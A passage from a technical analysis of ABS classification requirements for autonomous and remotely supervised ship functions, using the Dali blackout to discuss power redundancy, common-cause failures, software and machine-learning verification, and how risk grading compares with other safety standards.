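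Almost all of the difference in power and network requirements is between low-risk and medium-risk functions. High-risk functions face hardly any requirements beyond those for medium-risk ones, unless they belong to ABS's manoeuvring category. Whether a remotely supervised ballast function is Category II or III can decide whether it is medium or high risk, but a dispute over this has little effect on its power and network requirements. ABS's requirements for machine-learning models differ more between medium and high risk.

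The requirement for two power feeders covers the function's control, monitoring and alarm systems. It does not add a second supply for the steering pumps or the engine, which remain under the ordinary class rules. If the Dali had carried a collision-avoidance function with an uninterrupted power supply, its computer could have kept selecting manoeuvres that the ship could not carry out.

Different sections of a switchboard can also lose power together if one transformer feeds them all. An emergency switchboard gives better separation because it has its own generator, but that generator takes time to start. International rules allow 45 seconds, and the Dali's took 70, probably because a switch did not register in time that an air damper had opened. At 8.9 knots, a ship covers about 320 metres in 70 seconds, slightly more than the Dali's length. A battery can supply power until the generator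 starts.

ABS allows a battery in place of one feeder if, like the batteries at a shore station, it lasts through a handover of control. The basic calculation is

battery energy = power drawn × longest handover time

If the function's computers and displays draw 2 kilowatts, a handover of up to three minutes needs 0.1 kilowatt-hours, and one of up to 20 minutes needs about 0.67. These amounts are small, so an applicant has little reason to size the battery for an average operator instead of a slow one. Supplying power after the handover is harder, because the operator also needs powered controls and the battery requirement ends when control has passed.

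On a ship's own network, a designer can meet the single-failure requirement with duplicate cables and switches. For the link to shore, the requirement affects autonomous and remote control functions differently. An autonomous function can perform its critical tasks on board, so it may be able to continue for a while without the link. A remote control function cannot continue without it, so a medium-risk one needs either a second route for the signal or something on the ship that can take over.

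Protecting the command paths guards against forged commands, such as a false instruction to the ballast system, which duplicate links would carry as reliably as genuine ones.

The senior pilot of the Dali called his dispatcher by mobile phone 59 seconds after the blackout and asked for the bridge to be closed. The call saved lives because police stopped the traffic 48 seconds before the ship hit the bridge, although nobody warned the road workers. A remote operator would need the same ability to reach people near the ship. ABS requires two voice channels between the ship and the operator's station at the medium and high levels, but only where the operation needs voice contact. This requirement is in the chapter on autonomous functions, and the chapter on remote control has no equivalent. That is odd, since a remote controller with a failing video feed has at least as much need to talk to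 someone on the ship.

### When one cause removes both the function and the operator

An operator can correct a failure only if the equipment needed to do so still works. Engineers call an event that disables two safeguards at once a common-cause failure. A blackout can be one, because it can stop the function, the displays and the steering together.

The effect on the value of supervision can be large. Let n be the number of failures a year that leave the operator's controls working, m the share of those that the operator misses, and c the number of failures that disable the function and the operator's controls together. If no fallback catches the common-cause failures, then

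harmful failures per year = n × m + c

Suppose a function fails ten times a year and, as assumed earlier, its operator misses 5% of failures under continuous supervision and 25% under periodic supervision. If the controls always survive, there are 0.5 harmful failures a year under continuous supervision and 2.5 under periodic supervision, five times as many. If one of the ten failures also disables the controls, the figures become 1.45 and 3.25, and continuous supervision is only 2.2 times better, because closer supervision does not reduce c, the share of failures that also disable the controls. These numbers are invented, but ABS's matrix gives the same credit for continuous supervision whatever the value of c.

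For a remote operator, the shared weak point may be the communications link. If the link fails, an autonomous function runs unsupervised, which may be harmless for a time. If a blackout takes down both the link and the function, nobody ashore can intervene. A shore station that supervises several ships adds another shared weakness, because one power cut there leaves all of them unsupervised at once. Where one operator supervises four ships, the station's batteries should be sized for four handovers, possibly one after another.

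Duplicating equipment helps less when one cause can disable all the duplicates. Suppose that each of two satellite terminals has a 1% chance of failing on a voyage. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If one in ten of each terminal's failures comes from something they share, such as a mast or a power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.11%. ABS requires the network to survive "a single failure" but does not specify whether one event that disables both terminals counts as one.

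Human errors can be shared in the same way. The NTSB found that the crew of at least one other ship under the same manager had also used a flushing pump to feed generators. Two generators that depend on one such pump are not really backups for each other, even if the ship's drawings show them as redundant.

### What carries over to ships with fewer people

ABS's matrix would rate collision avoidance as low risk on a ship like the Dali, with an officer watching continuously. ABS would not require a second feeder for the function and relies on the officer as the backup. The Dali had a full bridge team at the controls, but the blackout that would have affected an autonomous function also took away their rudder and engine. This applies directly to autonomous ships, because a ship's momentum and its need for electricity to steer do not change with the number of crew.

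The recovery depended on the crew. An electrician happened to be in the engine control room and worked out in near darkness which half of the system had failed. If the ship had relied on an engineer who needed 20 minutes to wake up and get to the controls, the collision would have happened about 16 minutes before the engineer got there.

Roa, who manages machinery control engineering for the US Navy's unmanned vessels, lists in *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels* the manual work that an unmanned ship would have to automate. After a breakdown, crews find the fault, reset the safety devices and restart the equipment. A control system would have to confirm that the fault had cleared before resetting anything, which would probably take more sensors than ships now carry. After a blackout, it would have to start a standby generator, connect it to the dead switchboard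 and restart the essential motors one at a time to avoid overloading the generator.

Class rules already let ships leave an engine room unattended for up to 24 hours, with automatic changeover to standby pumps and automatic power management. Roa notes that these arrangements still rely on people to respond to alarms and restart machinery. During the Dali's second blackout, for example, the power management system connected another generator within three seconds, but the low-voltage side had no power for 29 more seconds, until the electrician closed the breakers.

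More automation would have shortened both blackouts, but it might not have kept the engine running. Designers have to choose in advance whether an engine should shut down to prevent damage or keep running and risk it, and the right choice depends on where the ship is. In the open ocean, shutting down is usually sensible. The NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard study ways for large single-engine ships to keep their propulsion and steering in restricted waters.

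Operating limits can reduce risks that spare equipment cannot. Roa expects the Navy's unmanned vessels to carry people when they enter and leave port. A concept of operations could also require an escort tug until the ship has passed the last bridge. The tug's engines and crew would not depend on the ship's switchboard, but it would have to be able to work safely at the ship's speed. The Dali had released its two tugs about 17 minutes before the blackout, as was normal in Baltimore, and the one that answered the pilot's call was 3.5 nautical miles away.

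## What each risk level requires of software, testing and machine-learning models

The risk level also determines how ABS checks the software behind a function. Software and testing requirements, like those for power and networks, increase mainly between low and medium risk. Requirements for machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote, increase with every step up in risk level. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

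| Requirement | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware | Rules for computer-based system Category II | Rules for Category III | Rules for Category III |
| Tests of critical software | Simulation or physical tests | Simulation and physical tests | Simulation and physical tests |
| Machine-learning model before use | Records of data, training and evaluation | As low | As low, plus a risk assessment of the model, simulations, and trials that include damaged sensors |
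| Machine-learning model in service | No separate duties | Version records, performance monitoring with alarms, triggers for retraining | As medium, plus a defined model operation envelope, with a fail-safe action or handover when the model leaves it |

The same requirements apply to remote control functions, where a model might, for example, highlight small boats on the operator's video feed.

### Software Categories II and III

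The software categories come from E22, the IACS Unified Requirement for shipboard computers, which sets much the same requirements for Category II as for Category III. The supplier must follow a recognised quality standard, describe how the system responds to faults, and test whether the software does its job, has the right settings and copes with abnormal inputs. Testers change the inputs and observe the outputs without looking at the code (black-box testing). A surveyor then watches tests of the system at the factory and on board, and tests of all the ship's control, monitoring and safety systems working together. The society approves each of these test programmes beforehand, but sees the supplier's own software test reports only if it asks for them.

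IACS's lists of documents and witnessed tests have identical entries for the two categories. The technical rules differ only on data links. A single data link failure must not cause the loss of a Category III function, and a Category III system may not use a wireless link unless the society has specifically considered it on the basis of an engineering analysis.

An ABS certificate for the K-Chief and K-Safe ship control systems requires "unit certification" for Category III systems under the 2025 rules. This may go further than IACS's requirements, but perhaps not by much, because IACS already expects a ship-specific certificate for every Category II and Category III system.

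The wireless restriction matters most for remote functions. A function that only remote operators supervise is nearly always medium or high risk, so its software has to meet the Category III rules. Such a function usually depends on a radio or satellite link, but it is unclear whether the restriction covers that link, since other clauses in the same passage concern wireless systems inside the ship. If the restriction applies, the applicant needs an engineering analysis before using the link.

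For both categories, IACS also requires local or manual means to make up for any loss in a remote control system. On an ordinary ship, an engineer can control the engine on site when the bridge controls fail. An uncrewed ship would need another solution, which ABS could accept because it allows "equivalent" requirements.

### Simulation and physical tests

At every risk level, ABS requires a plan for testing the software of critical systems. The plan must identify all the operational situations the function may encounter, including degraded sensors. Developers may test a low-risk function in these situations either by simulation or physically, but they must use both methods for medium-risk and high-risk functions.

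Physical tests alone could cover very few of the possible encounters. For example, a collision-avoidance test might vary the other ship's bearing (12 values), distance (6), course (8) and speed (5). That gives 2,880 encounters, and at half an hour each, a test ship would need 60 days without a break. With two other ships there are about 4.1 million combinations, even without varying the weather or visibility. A thousand simulators running at ten times real speed could run these in about nine days.

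A simulated ship may not behave like the real one. At a closing speed of 20 knots, a 30-second error in the simulated turning time amounts to about 300 metres. ABS therefore asks developers to validate their simulation models, for example by plotting simulated results against measurements from physical tests or by comparing the two with statistical tests.

ABS does not say whether "both" means testing every situation twice. Its rules on simulation call for a plan showing which items the developer will check physically and which by simulation, so an applicant could probably simulate thousands of encounters and repeat only a few at sea. That seems reasonable if those few include the hardest cases and the applicant uses them to check the simulator.

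### Records of data and training

ABS's requirements for "data analytics" cover machine learning, artificial intelligence, data mining and statistics, but the detailed ones mostly concern data-driven models and hybrid models that combine learning with physics. The detailed requirements might not apply to a collision-avoidance planner that follows hand-written rules for giving way, even if it is as complicated as a data-driven model.

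At every risk level, the developer of a model that finds ships in camera images, for example, has to record where the images came from, check whether they are good enough for the purpose, explain how missing or duplicate data was handled, and state the minimum amount of data needed for training. ABS also reviews the training method, the criteria for accepting the model and the results.

Training and test data must be independent of each other and have similar statistical properties. Developers can easily break the first condition by accident. If they film one voyage and put alternate frames into the two sets, the test images will be almost identical to the training images, and the model's test score will be too high. Putting all the footage from each voyage into the same set avoids this.

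Testing a model on data with statistical properties similar to those of its training data is fair, but it can miss failures in other conditions. A model trained and tested on summer images from the North Sea may score well and still do badly in tropical rain. At the low risk level, only the general software test plan would catch this problem, and only if the developer included rain in the tests.

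ABS sets no pass mark for a model; the developer proposes the acceptance criteria. A single overall score can hide a serious weakness. If buoys make up 5% of the test images, a fall in buoy recognition from 90% to 70% lowers the overall score by one percentage point, which a small improvement on ships would offset. ABS also asks for the final trained parameters, but a neural network may have millions of them, and a reviewer would learn little by reading them. Separate scores for buoys, small boats and large ships would be more useful.

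### Monitoring a model in service

At the medium level, the developer must record each version of the model, define what will trigger retraining, and provide alarms on the operator's display about the model's performance. The version records add little, because at every risk level ABS requires owners to manage model revisions as formal changes.

Monitoring is a more substantial addition, but it is difficult because a ship at sea has no list of correct answers to check the model against. One solution is to compare the camera model's detections with radar targets. If the model missed 2% of nearby ships in tests and now misses 6% because salt has built up on the lens, it will miss about 12 ships in 200 encounters instead of 4. A ship that meets 20 others a day needs ten days to reach 200 encounters. Monitoring can therefore reveal a gradual decline, but a sudden failure in fog could cause an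 accident before the figures changed much.

At the high risk level, ABS also requires developers to define a model operation envelope, because it accepts that they cannot test a data-driven model in every possible condition. The envelope sets out the conditions in which the model may operate, the acceptable range and quality of its input data, and which decisions count as reasonable. The system must monitor the model against this envelope, alert the operator if the model goes outside it, and take an action such as a fail-safe response or a transfer of control.

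For the camera model, the envelope might require at least two nautical miles of visibility. If fog reduced visibility below that limit, the system could alert the operator before the model missed a ship.

ABS says only that the monitoring must be at a "suitable frequency". With one check a minute, up to a minute of the operator's time to take over can pass before the next check. In the earlier example, the operator ashore had 140 seconds to take over, so 80 seconds would remain in the worst case.

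An envelope that limits each condition separately can also miss dangerous combinations. A developer may have trained the model on foggy days and clear nights, but never on fog at night. On a foggy night, visibility and light would each be within their limits, so no alert would sound. Developers can reduce this problem by limiting combinations of conditions, but they have to know which combinations matter.

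Developers of high-risk functions also have to assess how weaknesses in the model, such as too little data or a wrong assumption, could affect its decisions. They must define and test a remedy for any unacceptable effect. They have to run simulations that are as comprehensive as possible, then trials with damaged sensors, which should include sensors that still work but give wrong data. For example, if a wave knocks a camera 3 degrees out of line, the measured position of a ship two nautical miles away will be off by about 190 metres.

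ABS is less clear about which documents it wants for lower-risk functions. Its general submission list includes a risk assessment and an operation envelope for data models, without limiting either to high-risk functions. The list refers to the graded requirements, which presumably determine which documents each level needs, but an applicant with a low-risk or medium-risk function should confirm this with ABS early.

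### Testing a high-risk collision-avoidance function

In one example, an operator ashore continuously watches a cargo ship's collision-avoidance function and is its only supervisor. Radar and cameras feed a machine-learning model that identifies other ships, separate software chooses a manoeuvre, and the steering gear carries it out. The function's consequence category is III and its risk level is high. Tests must cover both normal operation and faults, with the fault tests linked to the hazards found in the risk assessment, and ABS may add tests.

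**Components.** The radar and steering gear use conventional technology, so the existing ship rules determine their tests. The machine-learning model may count as new technology, in which case ABS and the applicant agree on its tests during a separate qualification process for novel designs. A supplier may already hold a Product Design Assessment, ABS's review of a component for use on many ships. The certificate records the risk level it covers, so an assessment for low-risk functions would not cover this ship.

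**Simulation.** ABS accepts three methods, which replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step.

| Method | Real parts | Simulated parts | Example of an error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | None | Control logic, controller and ship | A rule that starts the turn too late |
| Software-in-the-loop | The program code | Controller and ship | Code that treats a distance in metres as feet |
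| Hardware-in-the-loop | The program code and the controller | Ship and sensor signals | A controller too slow to track 50 ships at once |

In model-in-the-loop testing, the control logic is still a mathematical description connected to a model of the ship. In software-in-the-loop testing, developers run the finished code on an emulated controller and repeat the model-in-the-loop test cases. Different results suggest a coding error. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the code runs on its final controller, and a simulator sends the controller's real inputs the signals they would receive on a ship. ABS notes that this set-up differs from the final installation only in the accuracy of the ship model and the developer's choice of test cases.

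Both differences matter for a function that relies on cameras. The simulator has to produce images, and if they lack sun glare or spray, the function may pass tests that it would fail at sea.

ABS's rules for testing the links between systems let the developer choose any one of the three methods. Its more demanding *Guide for Software Systems Verification* (2016) emphasises hardware-in-the-loop testing, but can lead only to a voluntary notation. IACS partly makes up for this by generally expecting the factory test to run the project's software on the actual hardware, although a society may agree to replicas or emulators.

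Before installation, testers connect the systems and create faults as realistically as they can. They might cut the power to check the battery supply, or simulate a failed compass to check whether the alarm sounds and the decision software stops using the compass. This shows whether the systems react correctly to each other's failures, which separate component tests cannot show.

On board, a surveyor watches the same function work with the ship's real equipment, including its alarms, emergency shutdowns and switchovers to standby systems. ABS also lists a simulated blackout, after which the function should restart automatically, "if appropriate to the assigned risk category level", but does not say which levels those are. The Dali's two blackouts are a good reason to include this test for any function that affects steering or propulsion.

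ABS says the manual takeover test of an autonomous function uses the controls on board, and it repeats this wording in its list of tests for the remote station. On this ship, the person who would take over is ashore. A separate test of transferring control between ship and shore covers this case, but the test programme should state that the shore operator steers the ship after the transfer.

Surveyors attend the remote station tests at both ends of the link. The testers interrupt, degrade and restore the link to show how the function performs without it and whether it resumes normal operation afterwards.

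The last tests check the whole function in every scenario in the concept of operations, and in rare failures that would have severe effects. Testers also look for behaviour that appears only when the systems work together. For example, when a ship heels in a sharp turn, a ballast function might pump water to correct the heel. The ship could then lean the other way once it steadied on its new course, even though neither the steering nor the ballast function had failed.

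ABS accepts a close simulation for these tests, but it says elsewhere that developers must demonstrate an autonomous function in its proposed operational setting, so simulation is unlikely to replace sea trials entirely. Judging the results is harder than running the tests. According to the interview in Naftika Chronika, authorities will expect evidence that such ships handle normal operations and credible failures at least as safely as conventional ones. ABS's test requirements don't turn this standard into a pass mark, so the applicant has to propose one.

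**Surveys in service.** ABS and the applicant agree on a programme of annual surveys and more thorough special surveys over a five-year cycle. The programme takes into account the critical systems from the risk assessment and the critical scenarios from the concept of operations. Surveyors also examine and test the remote station every year, again attending both on the ship and at the station. These requirements extend the annual and special surveys that ABS's *Rules for Survey After Construction* (2022) already included for ordinary automatic and remote-control systems. The survey chapter of the autonomy requirements does not distinguish between risk levels.

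A model that the developer retrains every three months would change several times between annual surveys. After a software upgrade, developers have to rerun earlier simulation tests to check that nothing has got worse. After retraining a machine-learning model, they should rerun all of them, because training it to recognise fishing boats better can also change how it classifies buoys.

### The steps between the levels

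Moving from low to medium risk changes the software category, but the categories differ little. Medium risk also requires both kinds of test, monitoring of machine-learning models and a second power supply, which are larger changes.

Moving a function from medium to high risk adds few requirements unless it uses machine learning. A remotely supervised ballast function that follows hand-written pumping rules would have to add a display showing the status of its power supplies, and little else. If the same function used a model to predict how the ship would heel, the developer would also have to assess the model's risks, run simulations and trials, and build the envelope monitoring.

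This makes some sense, because developers can inspect hand-written rules, and a learned model's response to unfamiliar data is harder to predict. But hand-written rules can also be wrong in situations nobody thought of, and ABS does not require an equivalent envelope, with automatic monitoring, for complicated software without machine learning.

ABS's decision to require envelope monitoring only at the high level is harder to defend. If an officer on board comes to the bridge only when an alarm sounds, collision avoidance is medium risk, so ABS does not require the system to detect when fog takes the model outside its envelope. Yet this officer depends on a timely alert at least as much as a remote operator who watches continuously. The concept of operations must state the function's limits at every risk level, but a person or system still has to notice when the ship exceeds them. ABS could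 require envelope monitoring for every machine-learning function with as-needed supervision, whatever its risk level.

### Whether the ordinary ship rules close the gap

If an officer on the bridge watches collision avoidance continuously, the function is low risk and its software has to meet only the Category II rules, even though its consequence category is III. ABS's ordinary ship rules, the *Rules for Building and Classing Marine Vessels* (January 2026 edition), apply in all cases, and the requirements for autonomous functions are added to them.

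IACS gives steering gear control, propulsion control and electric power systems as examples of Category III systems, so their software has to meet the stricter rules for that category whatever the risk level of the function that uses them. Radar and other navigation equipment that SOLAS requires has to meet statutory requirements instead.

The category of the software that chooses the manoeuvre is less certain. If its failure could immediately endanger the ship, E22's test would put it in Category III, and the ordinary rules would override the lower category assigned at a low risk level. But a supplier might build this software into the navigation equipment that SOLAS requires and argue that E22 does not apply to it. In that case, ABS's Category II requirement would be the only E22 standard left, and would add protection instead of weakening it.

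Either way, the choice of category has a limited effect, because the documents and witnessed tests are the same. A low-risk function also avoids other requirements, and the ordinary rules do less to replace those. E22 covers software versions, changes and responses to faults, but not training data or the conditions in which a learned model remains reliable. The developer of a low-risk function must document how they trained the model, but does not have to monitor its performance at sea or warn the officer when conditions differ from the training data. The officer must notice the model's mistakes unaided, the kind of task that the Royal Majesty's officers failed at for more than 34 hours.

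An autonomous platform may run several functions on the same servers. ABS requires those servers to meet its rules for computer-based systems, but does not say which category applies when one server runs both a low-risk maintenance planner and high-risk collision avoidance. The higher category is the sensible choice, since a fault in the planner could slow down or stop collision avoidance.

The gap also affects owners who later want to reduce the watch on board. Moving the supervision of collision avoidance ashore would require simulations, sensor-damage trials and an operation envelope for a model already in use. An owner who expects to make that move could have the supplier meet the requirements for the high risk level from the start, when collecting the missing data or changing the model is still easy.

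## Why verification effort is graded by risk

If an owner moves the supervision of collision avoidance ashore, ABS asks for much more evidence about the software, even if the software has not changed. ABS explains this only briefly, saying that it uses a "risk-informed approach" to set the prescriptive requirements for its verification and validation work. Prescriptive requirements are specific things that a design must have or a developer must do, such as fitting a second power feeder. ABS's documents do contain most of the premises of an argument for this approach.

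### The case for grading

Marine rules developed over the past century around ship systems such as propulsion, navigation and piping. ABS notes in its advisory that these systems have largely stayed the same. People who write rules for steering gear can draw on long experience of how it fails. Autonomous functions have no such record, and ABS accepts that conventional prescriptive requirements may not yet cover them fully.

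Most existing rules were also written for a crew that can see, decide and act in real time. In the Naftika Chronika interview, ABS called this the largest barrier to the wide use of autonomous and remotely operated ships. A required alarm on the bridge, for example, is of little use if nobody is there to hear it. ABS therefore asks applicants to identify the intent of each statutory requirement and show how they will meet it by other means. The look-out rule is intended to ensure that somebody notices danger in time. Cameras might do that, but the rule sets no standard for how good they have to be.

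The remaining premise, which ABS leaves unstated, is that reviewers, surveyors and test ships are scarce. Suppose a society has 200 hours to check two functions, and every 100 hours spent on a function halves the expected harm from its remaining faults. Before any checks, the expected harm is 100 units for one function and 1 unit for the other.

| How the society spends the 200 hours | Expected harm afterwards |
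|---|---|
| 100 hours on each function | 50.5 |
| All on the more dangerous function | 26 |
| All on the less dangerous function, because of a wrong grade | 100.25 |

Grading verification effort by risk nearly halves the harm if the grades are right but nearly doubles it if they are wrong. This is a good reason to set minimum requirements that apply whatever the grade. ABS does this, requiring even low-risk functions to have a concept of operations, a risk assessment, a software test plan and an operator who can take over.

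### Uniform checks, fixed rules and full risk calculation

Grading verification by risk can lead to arguments about grades, but a single standard would be too strict for some functions or too weak for others. If a society applied its high-risk standard to every function, a maintenance planner that used machine learning would need sensor-damage trials and a monitored operation envelope, and many owners would probably not install one. If it applied its low-risk standard, a collision-avoidance function supervised only from shore could go to sea after simulation alone or physical tests alone.

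Purely prescriptive rules are easy to check and predictable for designers, and two surveyors who apply the same list should reach the same answer. But someone has to know what belongs on the list. ABS acknowledges in its advisory that the industry has developed step by step and sometimes as a "knee-jerk reaction" to accidents, which is a poor way to learn about software that many ships may share. The advisory reverses the usual order, so that the rule-maker starts from a safety goal, works out what the function must do to meet it, and only then considers the systems. The current Requirements are a compromise that sets goals first, keeps fixed lists under them, and uses the risk level to choose between the lists.

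Full quantitative risk analysis would go further. Engineers would estimate how often each failure happens, multiply that by the harm it causes, and direct the most effort to the failures with the largest results. This works reasonably well for pumps and generators, because engineers can use service records to estimate how quickly they wear out. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software should not be exempt where engineers quantify other risks, but most of the paper explains why the numbers for software are so hard to get.

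Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and each one appears only when a particular combination of inputs occurs. A mechanical engineer can allow for uncertainty by making a shaft thicker than necessary, but software has no clear equivalent. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on running the software to find out how often it fails.

### What failure-free testing can prove

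Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model software failures as random events that arrive at a constant rate. If the function fails λ times per hour on average, then

chance of no failure in t hours = e^(−λt)

To claim fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours with 95% confidence, a developer needs a test long enough that a function failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Setting e^(−t/10,000) equal to 0.05 gives t = 10,000 × 3.0, or about 30,000 hours, which is 3.4 years of continuous running on one ship.

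| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Continuous running on one ship |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Fewer than 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Fewer than 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Fewer than 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | about 340,000 years |

The last row corresponds to a requirement for the most dangerous failures of civil airliners. One failure per 10,000 hours is a less demanding target. A fleet of 100 ships running all year at that rate would have about 88 failures. A single failure during the test would raise the hours needed from 30,000 to about 47,000, even if the developer did not change the software.

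Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after watching a program run for some time without failing:

chance of a further t failure-free hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the time the program has run so far without failure. After 30,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 30,000 without one. To have a 95% chance of running for a year without failure, it must already have run for 19 years without one.

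The obvious reply is to use simulators. A thousand of them at ten times real speed would get through 30,000 hours in three. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper computers have made very long tests feasible, but point out that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and to whatever decides if each result was correct. The total failure rate is the sum of two parts:

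λ = λ(simulator can reproduce) + λ(simulator cannot reproduce)

More simulated hours reduce the uncertainty about how often a function fails in the simulator, but not the uncertainty about how well the simulator matches conditions at sea. Suppose a developer claims one failure per 10,000 hours, but heavy rain on the radar causes a failure every 5,000 hours at sea. If the simulator has no rain, the function could run for a million simulated hours without a fault and still fail twice as often at sea as the developer claims.

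Software changes cause a different problem, because a repair can introduce a new fault. The strict approach is to restart the count of hours at sea after each change. A developer who retrains a model every three months would then need 14 ships running continuously to collect 30,000 hours on each version before the next was due.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are removed first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but finds the limit too high in practice for critical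 systems such as avionics.

Evidence of a good development process is the usual substitute for long tests, and much of what ABS requires at each level is evidence of this kind. By itself, it does not prove much. If a method has succeeded in all n projects so far, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which is encouraging for a maintenance planner but far too low for remote collision avoidance.

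Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind alone, although Littlewood and Strigini expect the gain to be moderate. ABS's mixture of documents, simulation, sea trials and human supervision is therefore sensible for high-risk functions, even though it does not yield a failure rate.

Supervised service could also supply operating hours that trials cannot. Twenty ships running the same software would log 30,000 hours in about two months, and an attentive officer would keep many of the failures from becoming accidents. Most of those hours would be quiet, so faults that appear only in heavy traffic might stay hidden. Even so, these hours are one of the better arguments for light verification requirements under close supervision, provided somebody records the failures. The risk matrix does not take that record into account, so collision avoidance is high risk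 once all supervision moves ashore, whether it has run for two months or ten years.

### Risk without frequency

The matrix does not include frequency, although ABS defines risk as frequency times consequence. In its advisory, ABS lists "How likely is it?" as one of three questions for any risk assessment.

Leaving a function's failure rate out of the grading is easy to defend. New software has no service record, and most of the early evidence about how often a function fails comes from verification. Using the failure rate to decide how much to verify would therefore be circular.

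Experience in other fields suggests that estimates of accident probability are not a safe alternative. According to *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), expensive analyses used to argue that accidents are improbable enough to authorise a system often turn out to be wrong.

This defence covers how often a function fails, but not how often the ship is in a situation where a failure would matter. An owner can estimate the second frequency from traffic records before the software exists. If other ships are close enough to be a danger 30% of the time on one route and 0.5% on another, the same function with the same failure rate is far more likely to cause a collision on the first. ABS omits this frequency as well, which is why it rates the ore carrier's unmanned bridge in the empty ocean as riskier than a staffed bridge near the coast.

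ABS could take a ship's area of operation into account when grading risk and review any change to it, as it already does with supervision levels, which owners can also change. Without that review, a grade based on quiet waters would be wrong after a new charter changed the ship's route.

Leaving out frequency also makes the grades hard to test against experience. If an applicant claimed one failure per 10,000 hours and a fleet then had ten in its first 10,000 hours, the claim would clearly be wrong. A "medium" grade cannot be checked this way because it does not include a failure rate.

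### Other standards that credit human recovery

Before ABS did so, IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, allowed less strict requirements for a machine when people could avoid harm. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and level 4 has the strictest requirements. One way to choose a level is to use a risk graph, a decision tree based on how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the danger, whether they could avoid it, and how often the dangerous event would occur without the safety system.

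Engineers answer the avoidance question with either "possible under certain conditions" or "almost impossible". They consider whether someone supervises the process, how quickly the danger develops and how easily people would recognise it. In the standard's example graph, answering "possible under certain conditions" can lower the required level by one step.

IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, sets firmer conditions for this credit. The operator must receive an alert that the safety system has failed and have an independent way to shut the process down or let people escape. The time available must exceed one hour or be definitely sufficient. A remote operator with 140 seconds to avoid a collision would struggle to meet these conditions, and an officer who receives no alert of a failure would not meet the first. ABS addresses similar concerns elsewhere in its requirements but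 does not make the credit depend on them.

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers grade each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in the relevant driving situation) and controllability (the share of drivers or other road users who could usually avoid the harm). Together, these grades determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, controllability affects the level as follows.

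| Controllability class | Share who can usually avoid harm | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Quality management only |
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | D |

Like ABS, the car industry leaves a system's failure rate out of the grade, but it includes exposure, which ABS does not. The grade falls by two steps if a dangerous situation takes up less than 1% of driving time instead of more than 10%.

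Engineers can test against the thresholds. The standard accepts 20 test drivers who all succeed as reasonable evidence for C2, although by the usual calculation this shows only that at least about 86% of drivers would succeed, at 95% confidence. Showing 99% would take 299 drivers without a failure, so a C1 rating usually depends on judgement. An engineer must still state what share of people would succeed, which an ABS applicant who claims continuous supervision never has to do.

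The case for such credit is somewhat stronger for a driver than for a ship's officer. The standard assumes a person who is already steering, whereas an officer who supervises collision avoidance may not have steered for weeks. But many situations at sea leave minutes to act, while a driver often has a second or two.

### Dynamic positioning and grading by consequence

Shipping has its own precedent for grading by consequence in dynamic positioning, which uses computer-controlled thrusters to hold a vessel in place without anchors, for example above an oil well. ABS counts it as automation, not autonomy. IMO guidelines, first issued in 1994 and revised in 2017, divide these systems into three equipment classes.

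| Equipment class | What the vessel must withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | No requirement to hold position after a single fault |
| 2 | A single fault in any active part, such as a generator, thruster or switchboard |
| 3 | A single fault in any part, including the loss of a whole compartment to fire or flooding |

The vessel's operator and its customer normally agree on the class for each job by analysing what would happen if the vessel lost position. A survey vessel that drifts off station may only lose time, but a drilling unit that drifts can damage a live well. The class does not depend on how often the software fails or how closely it is watched.

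IMO's positioning guidelines treat people in almost the opposite way to ABS. For classes 2 and 3, IMO counts one person's mistaken act as a single fault if it is reasonably foreseeable, and the vessel must hold position despite it. Operators stand watch at the controls, but this does not reduce the equipment the vessel needs. ABS has a similar rule for networks at its medium and high levels, where they must keep critical tasks going after a single failure. If ABS followed the positioning guidelines more closely, a Category III function would need the same backups regardless of who was watching it.

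Grading a function without credit for an officer who could take over would be safer for a ship like the Dali, where the people on the bridge could do little without power. It would also cost more, and the extra cost would fall on ships whose officers still navigate themselves and use the function only as help. The choice depends on whether the officer still has a working ship after losing the function. No one can hold a drilling unit over a well by hand for long in bad weather, so IMO had less reason to give credit for a human operator there.

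### Applicants who choose their own burden

The company that runs the ship proposes the supervision level, and its choice can save it a lot of money. If it claims continuous rather than periodic onboard supervision of collision avoidance, it avoids paying for a second power supply, one of the two kinds of test, and performance alarms for a machine-learning model. The claim adds almost no cost on a ship that already has an officer on the bridge.

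In ABS's defence, the supervision level appears in the class notation, which makes it a public commitment as well as a claim, and ABS reviews any change to it. Owners should also be free to reduce risk with people instead of equipment, if those people actually do the work.

The weak point is enforcement. ABS requires the company to document how it will ensure periodic checks, but its definition of continuous supervision, which earns the larger credit, has no such requirement. A surveyor who visits once a year will see an officer at the console, but that doesn't show whether someone is there between visits. ABS could close this gap by asking for the same documentation and for logs from the operator's station that show how the watch worked between visits.

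### Grades in place of analysis

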